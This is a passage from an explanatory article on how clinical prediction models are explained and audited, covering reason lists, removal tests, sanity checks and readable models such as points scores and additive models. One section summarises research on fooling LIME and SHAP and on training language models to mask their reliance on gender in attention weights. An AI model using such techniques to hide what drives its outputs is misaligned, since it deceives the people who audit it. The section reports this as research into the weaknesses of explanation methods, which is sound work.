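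None of these experiments involved patients. A doctor can always look back at the screen, so the memory limit matters more when a nurse has to relay the reasons by phone, as with Sepsis Watch. The limit on interactions applies even when the doctor can see the screen, and it suggests that a doctor could follow how three reasons work together but not how ten do.

### How many inputs hospital models use

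The National Early Warning Score, which the Royal College of Physicians in London published in 2012, is close to what a person can follow. *Implementation of an Electronic National Early Warning System to Decrease Clinical Deterioration* lists its six measurements: breathing rate, oxygen saturation, temperature, systolic blood pressure, pulse and level of consciousness. Hospitals across NHS England use the updated version, NEWS2, which still leaves out age, frailty and laboratory results, according to *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration*.

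Machine-learning models use far more variables than a short list of reasons can show. The second Epic sepsis model has 66. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025) describes a 97-variable model for ward patients, whose inputs include trends in vital signs, the time of day and nurses' assessments. The paper's results supported the model's clearance by the US Food and Drug Administration. *P-WIN deployment* (Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a model for children's intensive care with 550 variables, of which 335 concern medication. Prescience, the operating-theatre system, used 3,905. Sometimes outsiders cannot count the inputs. For example, Epic had not published the structure or variables of its general Deterioration Index when *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events* compared several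 warning systems.

The newest research models are transformers, the type of neural network behind chatbots. They read a patient's record directly, as a sequence of coded entries called tokens. In *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025) trained such models on 115 billion medical events from Epic's customers. The largest had a billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. *Curiosity-0826-4B* (Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that has 4.3 billion parameters and can read 16,384 tokens at once. The children's hospital models in *Tokenization Tradeoffs in Structured EHR Foundation Models* (2026) can read 32,768.

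Pickard, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *EHR-MPC*, counted the tokens in the records of 36,930 intensive-care patients. The median patient had 20,232, about 1,058 of them distinct. Their model, which simulates treatments for sepsis, reads 512 tokens at a time and combines the results from successive stretches of the record. Neither this research system nor Curiosity, a general prediction model, is a ward alert, but a hospital that built alerts on such a model would have to explain predictions based on thousands of entries.

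A token is also smaller than a variable. In Curiosity, a blood test takes one token when staff collect the sample and two more when the result arrives. An order for low-dose aspirin takes three tokens to identify the drug and up to three more for details such as dose and frequency. Attributing a prediction to each token would therefore give the aspirin order up to six numbers, which the software would have to add up before a doctor could use them.

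Both Epic models predict an event by simulating many possible futures for a patient and counting how often the event occurs. Waxler and colleagues suggest that clinicians could read individual simulated futures to understand what might lead to an outcome, and this might help a doctor think about what to watch for. But a doctor checking a sepsis alert wants to know which of the patient's 16,384 past tokens made sepsis likely, and a simulated future in which she develops it does not show this.

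### How much the top of the list covers

Suppose a model has 200 variables and all of them raise a particular patient's risk. The largest contribution is 1 unit, the next is 1/2, the next is 1/3, down to 1/200. The contributions total about 5.88 units, and the top three account for 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 1.83 units, or 31%. The table compares this pattern with one in which all 200 variables contribute equally.

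| Variables listed | Share if contributions shrink as 1/rank | Share if contributions are equal |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 31% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 50% | 5% |
| 46 | 75% | 23% |
| 111 | 90% | 55.5% |

Even when a few variables stand out, the many small contributions together matter. Expanding the list from three reasons to ten makes it longer than most people can hold in mind and still leaves out half the prediction. An interface can at least show how much the list omits by adding a line for all the other variables. If this patient's risk had risen by 14 percentage points under the 1/rank pattern, the list would attribute 4.4 points to the three named variables and 9.6 to "197 other variables".

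The share is harder to interpret when some variables lower the risk. Suppose the upward contributions total 30 points and the downward ones 16, which again gives a net rise of 14. Three variables worth 6, 5 and 4 points then account for 107% of the net rise, but only about a third of the 46 points of movement in both directions. A list with only upward reasons would also leave out 16 points of evidence against the alert.

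Leaving a variable off the list is different from leaving it out of the model. Tweedy and colleagues ran P-WIN every 30 minutes for three months in 2026 without showing its alerts to staff. The full model gave at least an hour's warning of 73% of emergencies, such as a cardiac arrest or an unplanned breathing tube, and a 12-variable version did so for 69%. With only 99 emergencies, the difference was not statistically significant, but the smaller versions had been less accurate in an earlier study of past records.

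However, the two versions could give very different reasons. For one child who needed a breathing tube 62 minutes after the alert, the full model's ten leading factors included pulse, breathing rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation. The 12-variable version used none of these, and neither did the versions with 24 and 42 variables. The smaller models presumably got much of the same information from other variables. Tweedy and colleagues think the full model's reasons may be more specific to each patient, but they did not test whether doctors would find them more useful.

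### Many inputs and complicated calculations

A model with 200 variables can still be simple. If it adds up a separate contribution from each variable, the effect of one variable does not depend on the values of the others. Nobody could take in all 200 contributions during a ward round, but a doctor could check any one of them, and the contributions left off a short list of reasons would not change the meaning of those on it.

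When the variables in a model interact, a short list of reasons is no longer reassuring. With 200 variables, there are 19,900 possible pairs and more than 1.3 million groups of three. Most of these will have little or no effect in any real model, but a doctor who sees lactate on a list of three variables cannot tell whether its contribution would disappear if one of the 197 unlisted variables changed.

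A model with very few inputs can be hard to follow for the same reason. Five yes-or-no findings have only 32 combinations, so a card listing the risk for each would describe the model completely. But if all five findings interact, understanding the card is the kind of problem on which Halford's participants were guessing. In an extreme case, the model predicts sepsis whenever an odd number of the five findings is abnormal. Suppose each finding is abnormal in half of all patients, independently of the rest. A patient with all five abnormal has a predicted risk of 100%, against an average of 50%, and each finding has a Shapley value of 10 percentage points. The list of reasons includes every input and its numbers add up correctly, but it doesn't show that the predicted risk would drop to zero if any one finding were normal.

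No useful clinical model would behave this strangely, but the example shows why the number of inputs is a poor measure of how well a list can explain a model. A short, complete list can mislead when the effects interact, even though a long list of additive effects is clear, if tedious.

### The smallest set that settles an alert

One way to make a list of reasons trustworthy is to require that the values of the listed variables determine the prediction, whatever values the other variables take. The smallest set of variables that meets this requirement is called a sufficient set. For an alert, the prediction is whether the risk passes the threshold.

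Under the points score from the first section, the surgical patient has four points, and an alert requires three. Her lactate (two points) and breathing rate (one) already add up to three, so these two variables are a sufficient set and her blood pressure doesn't affect the alert. In the machine-learning model, all three measurements are necessary. When only two are known, the average estimate is at most 11%, so at least one value of the third must put her below the 15% threshold.

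Sufficient sets can be very large. In the earlier model with 200 contributions, the patient's risk rose 14 points, from 4% to 18%. If a variable adds nothing when it is normal, the known variables must supply more than 11 of those points to guarantee an alert. That takes 57 variables if the contributions shrink as 1/rank and 158 if they are equal, so a list of three reasons can't guarantee an alert in either case.

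Explanations with this kind of guarantee have no typical size, because size depends on the model, the patient and how far the risk is above the threshold. They are often too long, though. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (Izza, Huang and colleagues, 2023) calls size perhaps their most visible drawback.

The smallest set is also hard to find for some models. For a weighted sum, the software can rank the variables by how much each could change the total and add them in that order until the outcome is certain. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) proves that no similarly fast method exists for decision trees unless P = NP, which would mean that a huge class of problems that appear intractable can be solved efficiently. The problem is harder still for neural networks, where even checking a proposed set means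 confirming that no combination of values for the remaining variables could reverse the prediction.

Software can find a set of variables that guarantees the prediction and from which none can be dropped, though a different set might be smaller. It starts with all the variables and tries removing them one at a time, putting a variable back if the prediction is no longer guaranteed without it. With 200 variables, this takes 200 checks. Izza and Marques-Silva (2021), in *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT*, found that programs designed for logic problems could often find such a set quickly for a large collection of decision trees, although the worst cases remain intractable.

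Another compromise is to ask for variables that determine the model's prediction in, say, 95% of cases. This ignores rare combinations and can shorten the list considerably, but the calculation is still hard. *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2021) proves that in general no efficient method can find even a useful approximation to the smallest such set, again unless P = NP.

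### Testing a list by removing variables

Most researchers give up the guarantee and measure how much a list matters to the model. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *ERASER*, a set of tests for language software, defined two measures that are now common:

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=f(x)-f(x_{\setminus R})\qquad\text{sufficiency}=f(x)-f(x_R)$$

The model's prediction for the patient is $f(x)$, and $R$ is the set of listed variables. The prediction becomes $f(x_{\setminus R})$ when the software removes the listed variables, and $f(x_R)$ when it removes all the others. Comprehensiveness is the drop $f(x) - f(x_{\setminus R})$. It should be high, because the prediction should fall sharply without the variables that matter. Sufficiency is the drop $f(x) - f(x_R)$. Despite its name, it should be low, because the prediction should change little if the list contains everything important. Sufficiency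 is measured for one patient and doesn't guarantee how the model would behave if the variables had other values.

The surgical patient's estimates give these scores, in percentage points:

| Variables listed | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate | 10 | 11 |
| Lactate and breathing rate | 13 | 7 |
| All three | 14 | 0 |

Removing both lactate and breathing rate takes away 13 of the 14 points, so a list of these two reasons looks nearly complete. Keeping only these two preserves just 7 points, which makes the same list look half complete. The results differ because of interactions with blood pressure, which disappear when the software removes either side of the interaction. In a purely additive model, the score left after removing the two and the score from keeping only the two would always add up to the full 14 points.

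Both measures depend on how long the list is. The area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, avoids choosing a length by removing the variables one at a time, from the top of the list down, and averaging the drop:

$$\text{AOPC}=\frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=0}^{K}\bigl[f(x)-f(x_{\setminus R_k})\bigr]$$

$R_k$ is the set of the top $k$ variables and $K$ is the number of removals. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2017) introduced the measure for images in *Evaluating the Visualization of What a Deep Neural Network Has Learned*. For the surgical patient, the Shapley order of lactate, breathing rate and blood pressure gives (0 + 10 + 13 + 14)/4 = 9.25 points, and the reverse order gives 8. A better order scores higher because the prediction falls sooner. The score has no fixed scale, so it can rank two lists for the same patient and model but cannot show whether 9.25 is good in itself.

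### What replaces a removed value

All these tests have the same problem that made Shapley values ambiguous, because the software has to replace each value it removes.

The same list of reasons for the same prediction can look important or worthless depending on the comparison. Replacing the surgical patient's breathing rate with that of the hospital's average patient lowers her estimate from 18% to 10%. Replacing it with the rate of other people recovering from the same operation, who breathe as fast as she does, leaves the estimate unchanged.

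Replacing a heart rate with zero might raise the model's estimate, because a heart rate of zero describes a patient in cardiac arrest. Marking a lactate test as never done might lower the estimate for the wrong reason, because the model may have learned that doctors skip the test when they are not worried. An explanation method can also gain an unfair advantage if its baseline happens to match the replacement used to evaluate it.

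Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to avoid unnatural inputs by retraining the model after each removal, so that it could learn what the replacements meant. On image-recognition tasks, several popular methods, including integrated gradients, then did no better than choosing parts of the picture at random. But a retrained model may rely on different variables from the original. If a hospital removes systolic blood pressure and retrains, the new model may use mean blood pressure and predict just as well. That would show that other variables carry the same information, but the original model may still have relied on systolic pressure.

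### A comparison on hospital records

Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, applied removal tests to neural networks that read hospital records over time. They trained three networks on each of three tasks: predicting death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. They explained about 1,000 predictions per task with six methods and compared these explanations with a randomly chosen list. They calculated an overall score by multiplying comprehensiveness by one minus sufficiency.

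The table shows the number of network and task combinations in which each method beat the random list, and the number in which it beat integrated gradients. Gradient-weighted attention works only on networks that use attention, so it has six combinations instead of nine.

| Method | Beat a random list | Beat integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Integrated gradients | 9 of 9 | – |
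| SHAP | 9 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| GIM | 7 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| DeepLIFT | 6 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| LIME | 6 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

DeepLIFT and GIM, which trace a prediction backwards through the layers of a network, sometimes did worse than chance, as did LIME. A hospital using LIME on one of these networks could have shown doctors reasons that mattered less to the prediction than variables picked at random.

The best-performing method multiplies attention weights by gradients, which may help explain its success, since large attention weights alone do not show what raised a patient's risk. Its one poor result was on a network that predicted length of stay correctly only 24% of the time, compared with about 58% for the other two networks.

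The methods also differed in speed. Fan and colleagues estimated that explaining all 137,778 predictions of death would take 300 hours with SHAP and 64 with LIME. Integrated gradients was 36% faster than LIME, and gradient-weighted attention was about 15 times faster than integrated gradients. Fan and colleagues conclude that SHAP and LIME are impractical for such models. This is convincing for auditing a whole hospital's data, but less so for explaining a single alert, since SHAP would take about eight seconds per prediction.

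The table counts wins but does not show how large they were. The paper also does not specify what replaced a removed value, and another choice might change the order. Success here does not contradict the finding of Bilodeau and colleagues that SHAP and integrated gradients are close to guessing when used to infer the effect of a small change in a measurement. A method can identify variables whose removal matters without showing how the prediction changes if lactate rises slightly.

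### Tests that scramble the model

Some tests of explanations alter the model instead of the patient's record. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) studied methods that highlight the parts of a picture behind a network's answer. They replaced the network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. They also trained networks on pictures with shuffled labels, so there was no real pattern to learn. In both cases, an explanation that reflects the model should change.

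When researchers randomised the model's upper layers, plain gradients changed, but a method called guided backpropagation produced almost the same picture as before. That picture resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without having learned anything. People had found such pictures convincing because they outlined the right object, which made the explanations plausible even though they were not faithful to the model.

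A hospital's data staff could run a similar check on an alert. They would shuffle the outcomes in the training records to break any link between sepsis and the measurements, retrain the model, and generate a new explanation of the surgical patient's score. If lactate still came first, the list might reflect little more than how unusual her lactate was. Integrated gradients can have this problem because it multiplies each gradient by the difference between the patient's value and the baseline, so an extreme value tends to rank high even if the model has learned nothing. The attributions should be small in that case, but doctors wouldn't see this if the interface showed only the ranking.

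Passing the test shows only that an explanation depends on the model, and such an explanation can still describe the model wrongly.

### Harmless reasons for a biased model

In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) deliberately built discriminatory models whose explanations looked innocent. They used data on criminal defendants, loan applicants and community crime rates. Their method exploited the way LIME and the sampling version of SHAP test a model on altered copies of a case, many of which look unlike any real case.

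The researchers trained a detector to recognise these artificial copies. Their program sent real cases to a model that decided by race or sex alone, and sent artificial copies to a model that used an irrelevant variable. The explanation methods therefore received outputs mostly from the harmless model, and often reported the irrelevant variable as the main reason for a decision that depended on race or sex.

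Detection would be easy with medical records, because filling in absent values without matching them to the patient produces many impossible combinations. The conditional version of SHAP avoids these combinations, so it would be harder to fool this way.

Attention weights can also be manipulated. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2020) trained language models to put very little attention on words such as "he" and "she" while still using them to make predictions. The models lost little accuracy, and people who saw the manipulated weights tended to believe that a biased model did not rely on gender.

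Both teams set out to deceive, but a hospital is more likely to encounter the same weakness by accident. A model's behaviour on unrealistic patients is largely a by-product of training, so an explanation that depends on that behaviour can miss what the model does with real patients. This matters most when the vendor keeps the model secret and the hospital can inspect only the explanations.

A hospital can check a model for bias directly by comparing its errors in different groups of real patients. Tweedy and colleagues did this for P-WIN, which caught 83% of emergencies in white patients and 57% in black patients. The ten reasons attached to a single child's alert could not have revealed this gap. With so few emergencies, the gap could have been due to chance (p = 0.07), and the researchers plan to keep monitoring it.

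## Models simple enough to read, and what accuracy they give up

A hospital can avoid the problems of post hoc explanations by using a readable model. The main kinds are points scores, additive models and short rule lists. A computer can fit each of them to past records, just as it fits a neural network. A readable model may be less accurate, and the size of the loss varies a great deal with the kind of data.

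### Points scores

A points score gives each finding a small whole number of points and turns the total into a risk. A score called 2HELPS2B estimates the risk of seizures from an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity. Researchers built it with a machine-learning method from 5,427 recordings, according to *BIRDs (Brief Potentially Ictal Rhythmic Discharges) watching during EEG monitoring*. BIRDs are short bursts of rhythmic activity that may be the start of a seizure, and they earn two points. Each of these findings earns one:

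- a past seizure
- repeating discharges or slow waves on one side of the brain
- any repeating pattern faster than two cycles per second
- extra "plus" features in a repeating pattern
- isolated discharges of the kind seen in epilepsy

| Total points | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 or 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of seizures | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | over 95% |

A hypothetical patient has had a seizure before, and her EEG shows BIRDs and isolated discharges. She scores 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, which corresponds to a seizure risk of 73%. If her family explains that the earlier "seizure" was a faint, her doctor can subtract a point and read the new risk, 50%, from the table. Each extra point multiplies the odds of a seizure by about 2.7.

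The points can still be misread, because the two points for BIRDs measure only what BIRDs add to the other findings on the list. A patient with BIRDs and no other finding has a 27% risk of seizures, but 69% of all patients with BIRDs had seizures, presumably because most of them had other findings too.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes how a program called RiskSLIM fits scores of this type. It looks for the whole-number weights that minimise

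$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\Bigl(1+e^{-y_i\sum_j b_j x_{ij}}\Bigr)+\lambda\sum_j \mathbf{1}[b_j\neq 0],\qquad b_j\in\{-10,\dots,10\}$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is the value of finding $j$ in patient $i$, $b_j$ is the number of points assigned to that finding, and $y_i$ is 1 if the patient had the outcome and −1 if not. The first term is the usual logistic regression loss, which is larger when the score favors the wrong outcome. The second adds $\lambda$ for every finding with nonzero points, which keeps the score short.

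Requiring whole-number weights makes it hard to find the best score. With 20 candidate findings and 21 possible weights for each, there are about 3 × 10²⁶ possible scores. RiskSLIM can rule out most of them without trying them, and for a moderate number of variables it finds the best or nearly the best score within minutes. Rounding the weights of an ordinary logistic regression is easier but tends to lose accuracy. One of Rudin's medical collaborators spent months adding, dropping and rounding variables by hand.

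### Additive models with chosen pairs

A points score usually treats a finding as present or absent. A generalised additive model instead draws a curve for each variable, so that risk can rise, level off or fall as the measurement changes. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, add a few pairs of variables to the curves:

$$g(\mathbb{E}[y])=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{(i,j)\in P} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

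The left side is the predicted risk, expressed here as log-odds. The constant $\beta_0$ sets the average risk, $f_j$ is the curve for variable $j$, and $f_{ij}$ is a heat map for each pair of variables in the chosen set $P$.

The computer first fits the curves, typically by adding up many small decision trees that each use one variable. It then ranks every pair of variables by how well the pair accounts for the remaining errors and keeps the best few, testing on held-out patients to decide how many to keep. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes a widely used version from Microsoft Research, the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM).

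Suppose an additive model gives the surgical patient the same risk estimates as before when only one measurement is abnormal: 7% for lactate, 6% for breathing rate and 5% for blood pressure. Adding the three effects on the log-odds scale gives her a risk of 12.7%, which is below the 15% threshold, so the software sends no alert. Including the three pairs raises the estimate to 16.4%, so the software sends an alert. The original model's estimate of 18% also includes an effect that appears only when all three measurements are abnormal, which a grid for two variables cannot represent.

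### Short rule lists

A rule list is a series of if-then statements that the reader follows from the top until one applies. Rudin's example predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, then for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, then for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from one Florida county, these three rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool that uses more than 130 factors.

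The program that produced the list, CORELS, minimises the share of wrong predictions plus a penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, the list includes a rule only if it lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. CORELS proves that no other list of the permitted rules has a lower total, and it took less than a minute on the Florida data.

This way of counting errors suits re-arrest, which is common, but not sepsis. A rule that flags 100 patients, of whom 25 have sepsis, corrects 25 predictions and makes 75 others wrong, so the program would leave it out, even though an alert that is right one time in four is good by current standards. A hospital that wants a rule list for rare events has to weight a missed case more heavily than a false alert.

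Additive models can fail in a similar way. In *Medical Heuristic Learning* (2026), which uses a language model to build clinical rules, researchers trained an EBM on 1,000 people for comparison. The EBM detected 952 of 1,500 test cases when the training data had equal numbers of sick and healthy people, but only 13 when it had ten healthy people for every sick one. A lower cutoff would probably have caught many of the missed cases.

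### The asthma finding

The best-known argument for readable models in medicine comes from a mid-1990s project recounted by Caruana and his co-authors. The project aimed to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. It compared models by AUROC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome than to one who does not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. On one set of records, a neural network reached 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77.

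The team rejected the network because a different model, made up of rules, had learned that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The team's doctors thought the pattern was probably real, according to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. Doctors considered asthma so dangerous in pneumonia that they usually sent patients with both straight to intensive care. The treatment there worked so well that these patients died less often than others.

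Using the pattern to decide whom to admit would have been dangerous. A model that had learned it would rate people with asthma as low-risk and suggest sending them home without the care that had kept such patients alive.

The network had almost certainly learned the same thing. The team could have repaired this fault, for example by retraining without the asthma variable, but had no way to find others like it. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have looked safe because they received extra care. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but the team could correct it by changing one weight.

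The team never used the network on patients. A team today could use Shapley values to look for the asthma effect in a network, but they would still have to recognise it as a fault and notice other faults they had not thought to look for.

Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem in 2015, using data on 14,199 patients from the project and 46 variables. They also used 3,956 variables to predict which patients would be back in hospital within 30 days of going home. The table shows the AUROC of each model.

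| Model | Death from pneumonia | Return within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model, no pairs | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest (many averaged trees) | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The additive model with pairs was the most accurate for pneumonia and practically tied with boosted trees for readmission. Its lead over logistic regression on pneumonia came largely from the curves. Medical experts had cut age and other measurements into ranges for the logistic regression, and with those same ranges, the additive model's AUROC fell by about 0.01.

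The curves showed the asthma effect again, along with two similar effects that the original researchers had missed, one for chronic lung disease and one for a history of chest pain. They also exposed a fault in the data. The heart-rate curve was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute because somebody had entered normal heart rates as zero, which left no patient with a recorded value in that range.

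Whether the asthma effect needs repair depends on the model's purpose. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, points out that the unrepaired model is correct for an insurer, who wants to forecast deaths under usual care.

### Why a hundred curves are readable only in part

The pneumonia model has 56 terms (46 curves and 10 pairs), and an expert could go through them all in an afternoon. The readmission model has 4,456 terms, of which Caruana and colleagues showed only the six largest for each of three patients. They conceded that six terms do not give a complete explanation.

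Even a hundred curves are hard to interpret, because the variables overlap. One of the three patients had been admitted to hospital 40 times. The model has separate curves for all past admissions and for those in the last 12, six and three months, and these curves added 0.31, 0.30, 0.28 and 0.21 to his log-odds. Each effect looks modest on its own, raising the odds by roughly a quarter to a third, but together they triple the odds. A reader who wants to know how much frequent admissions matter has to find all four curves and add up their contributions.

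How much a curve changes a patient's probability also depends on where the patient starts. A contribution that triples the odds raises one patient's probability from 9% to about 23% and another's from 50% to 75%. A doctor can therefore check any single contribution but cannot predict from a few curves what the whole model will do. With a model of this size, the doctor again has to rely on a short list of the largest contributions, although these are at least the ones the model actually used.

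### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions, in medicine or criminal justice, should rest on readable models. One reason is that a post hoc explanation cannot be perfectly faithful to the model, as Jacovi and Goldberg also point out. If it were, it could replace the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case in ten, and the user cannot tell which cases those are.

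This objection is strongest against explanations that use a simpler model to imitate the original. It applies less to Shapley values, which divide a single prediction exactly among the model's inputs, though they also have limits.

Rudin also points out that people often know things that aren't in the database. The nurse whose patient had just been for a walk could subtract the heart-rate point from a points score, but with a complex model she could only guess how much the walk had affected the prediction. Long lists of inputs also make mistakes more likely. If staff enter 130 factors by hand with a 1% error rate, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error.

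The boldest claim in Rudin's argument is that readable models usually give up no accuracy when the data consist of meaningful variables. Rudin bases this on the Rashomon set, which is all the models that predict almost as well as the best one. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gives an example using data on loan applicants. Boosted trees reached an AUROC of 0.789, an eight-layer neural network 0.792, logistic regression 0.801 and a readable additive model 0.806.

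*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) proves the idea under certain conditions. The proof assumes that every complex model has a simple one within some distance $\delta$ of it in the space of possible models. If the Rashomon set is filled with balls of radius $\delta$ that do not overlap, the centre of each ball is a good model, so each ball contains a simple model that is also good. The more balls fit, the more simple and accurate models there are, and a researcher can know that they exist before searching for one.

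When outcomes depend partly on chance, complex models tend to fit accidents of the training data, so their advantage shrinks on new patients and many different models end up about equally good. Whether a patient deteriorates in the next day surely depends partly on chance.

*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) acknowledges, however, that problems with little noise may have fewer good models to choose from. The proof also fails if simple models cannot come close to the complex ones, for example when the input is a raw image and the simple model has to work pixel by pixel.

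A large Rashomon set also helps explain why equally accurate models can give different reasons for the same prediction, even when the models are readable. In the loan data, scrambling one credit rating raised the boosted trees' error measure by 18% but the additive model's by only 1%.

Rudin proposes that regulators forbid a complex model wherever a readable one performs equally well, or at least make companies report how well readable models do on the same task. The second proposal would settle many arguments, because the accuracy lost by using a readable model differs from task to task.

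### Where larger models win on hospital records

The largest comparison is of ward alerts. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) tested six warning scores on 362,926 hospital stays in Connecticut. eCART, a boosted-tree model with 97 variables, had an AUROC of 0.895, compared with 0.829 for the hand-calculated National Early Warning Score (NEWS).

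At its high-risk threshold, NEWS flagged 51,491 stays and missed 5,455 of the 16,693 in which a patient died on the ward or went to intensive care. eCART missed 3,982 of them, 27% fewer than NEWS, while flagging 46,682 stays, 9% fewer.

A more complex model is not always better. Epic's Deterioration Index scored 0.808 in the same test, below NEWS. At the moderate threshold it flagged 6,170 more stays than NEWS and caught 370 fewer cases.

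Part of eCART's lead over NEWS comes from its extra information. NEWS uses six measurements, and experts chose the points it assigns to them. eCART also uses laboratory results and trends, such as the highest breathing rate in the past day. A readable model could use this information too, so not all of eCART's lead can be attributed to NEWS being simple enough to read.

Churpek and colleagues compared the new eCART with an older version based on logistic regression, across 1.8 million admissions. The AUROC was 0.834 for the new model, 0.775 for the old one and 0.766 for NEWS. The logistic version needed roughly two-thirds more alerts than the new one to catch about 38% of the danger periods before a deterioration. The two versions also used different inputs, so the comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of model complexity. Both studies list AgileMD, the company behind eCART, among their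 affiliations.

Several newer studies fit different models to the same patients. *An interpretable data-driven approach to optimizing clinical fall risk assessment* (2026) covers falls in hospital, and *A Domain-Structured Ensemble Framework for Perioperative Outcome Prediction* (2026) covers surgery. *Explainable Machine Learning for Sepsis Outcome Prediction* (2026) uses Romanian records, with and without diagnoses as inputs. *CEHR-XGPT* (2025) reports a transformer's results on a public benchmark. The table gives the AUROC.

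| Prediction | Readable model | Larger model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | 0.91 (points score) | 0.94 (boosted trees) | 0.03 |
| Outcome of surgery | 0.809–0.821 (logistic regression) | 0.849 (boosted trees) | 0.028–0.040 |
| Outcome of sepsis, with diagnoses | 0.811 (logistic regression) | 0.862 (boosted trees) | 0.052 |
| Outcome of sepsis, without diagnoses | 0.720 (logistic regression) | 0.662 (boosted trees) | −0.058 |
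| Intensive care, long stay or readmission | 0.719 (logistic regression) | 0.824 (transformer) | 0.105 |
| New diagnoses in the next year | 0.749 (logistic regression) | 0.707 (transformer) | −0.042 |

Larger models score higher than smaller ones more often than not, usually by 0.03 to 0.05, but a smaller model can come out ahead when the inputs or the predicted outcome change. The transformer's worst result was for coeliac disease, where it scored 0.557, close to guessing, while logistic regression scored 0.758. A large model may need more examples than an uncommon diagnosis provides.

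The falls study also shows that comparing a complex model with a poor readable one can make the accuracy lost to readability look much larger than it is. The hospital's existing points score had an AUROC of 0.86. Letting a computer choose the points and add variables from the record raised it to 0.91, which closed more than half of the gap to boosted trees. With both scores set to catch 95% of falls, false alarms dropped from 46% to 33% of the patients who did not fall.

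Logistic regression and points scores may also be the wrong readable models to compare with complex ones. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compared models on 40 datasets, not all of them medical. The EBM, an additive model, averaged 0.919, and two kinds of boosted trees averaged 0.917. On the 24 real-world datasets, the better of the two kinds of boosted trees scored 0.001 higher than the EBM. For ordinary tables of variables, a good additive model gives up almost no accuracy, while the shorter rule-based models in the test gave up about 0.01.

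### Text, waveforms and images

Readable models need meaningful variables, which raw text, waveforms and images do not supply. Gao, Wolpin and colleagues (2025), in *Count-Based Approaches Remain Strong*, had language models summarise patients' coded records in words and then predicted eight outcomes from the summaries. Models that used counts of diagnoses and prescriptions had the higher AUROC for five of the eight. These count-based models were boosted trees and another complex model, so the result supports using simple inputs but not readable models. The study also left out doctors' notes, which can contain facts missing from the codes.

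The accuracy gap between simple and complex models is wide for electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. A standard ten-second ECG contains 30,000 numbers, none of which means anything on its own. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Structural Heart Disease from Electrocardiograms via a Generalized Additive Model*, looked for faulty valves and other structural problems. Logistic regression on seven ordinary variables, such as age and heart rate, had an AUROC of 0.748, while a neural network that read the whole waveform had 0.820.

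The difference was larger still for leaking heart valves. In *Deep learning model for identifying significant tricuspid regurgitation using standard 12-lead electrocardiogram*, neural networks had AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.87, and boosted trees had 0.71. The networks found about 80% of the cases and the trees 12%, but the trees also raised far fewer false alarms, so these percentages were not measured at equal numbers of alerts. A network's AUROC dropped to 0.74 at another hospital.

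A network that reads ECG waveforms does not always predict much better than a simpler clinical score. For blocked coronary arteries, *Deep learning on electrocardiogram waveforms to stratify risk* reports 0.741 for a network that read the ECG and 0.733 for a clinical score based on logistic regression. A network that used both the ECG and clinical data reached 0.807.

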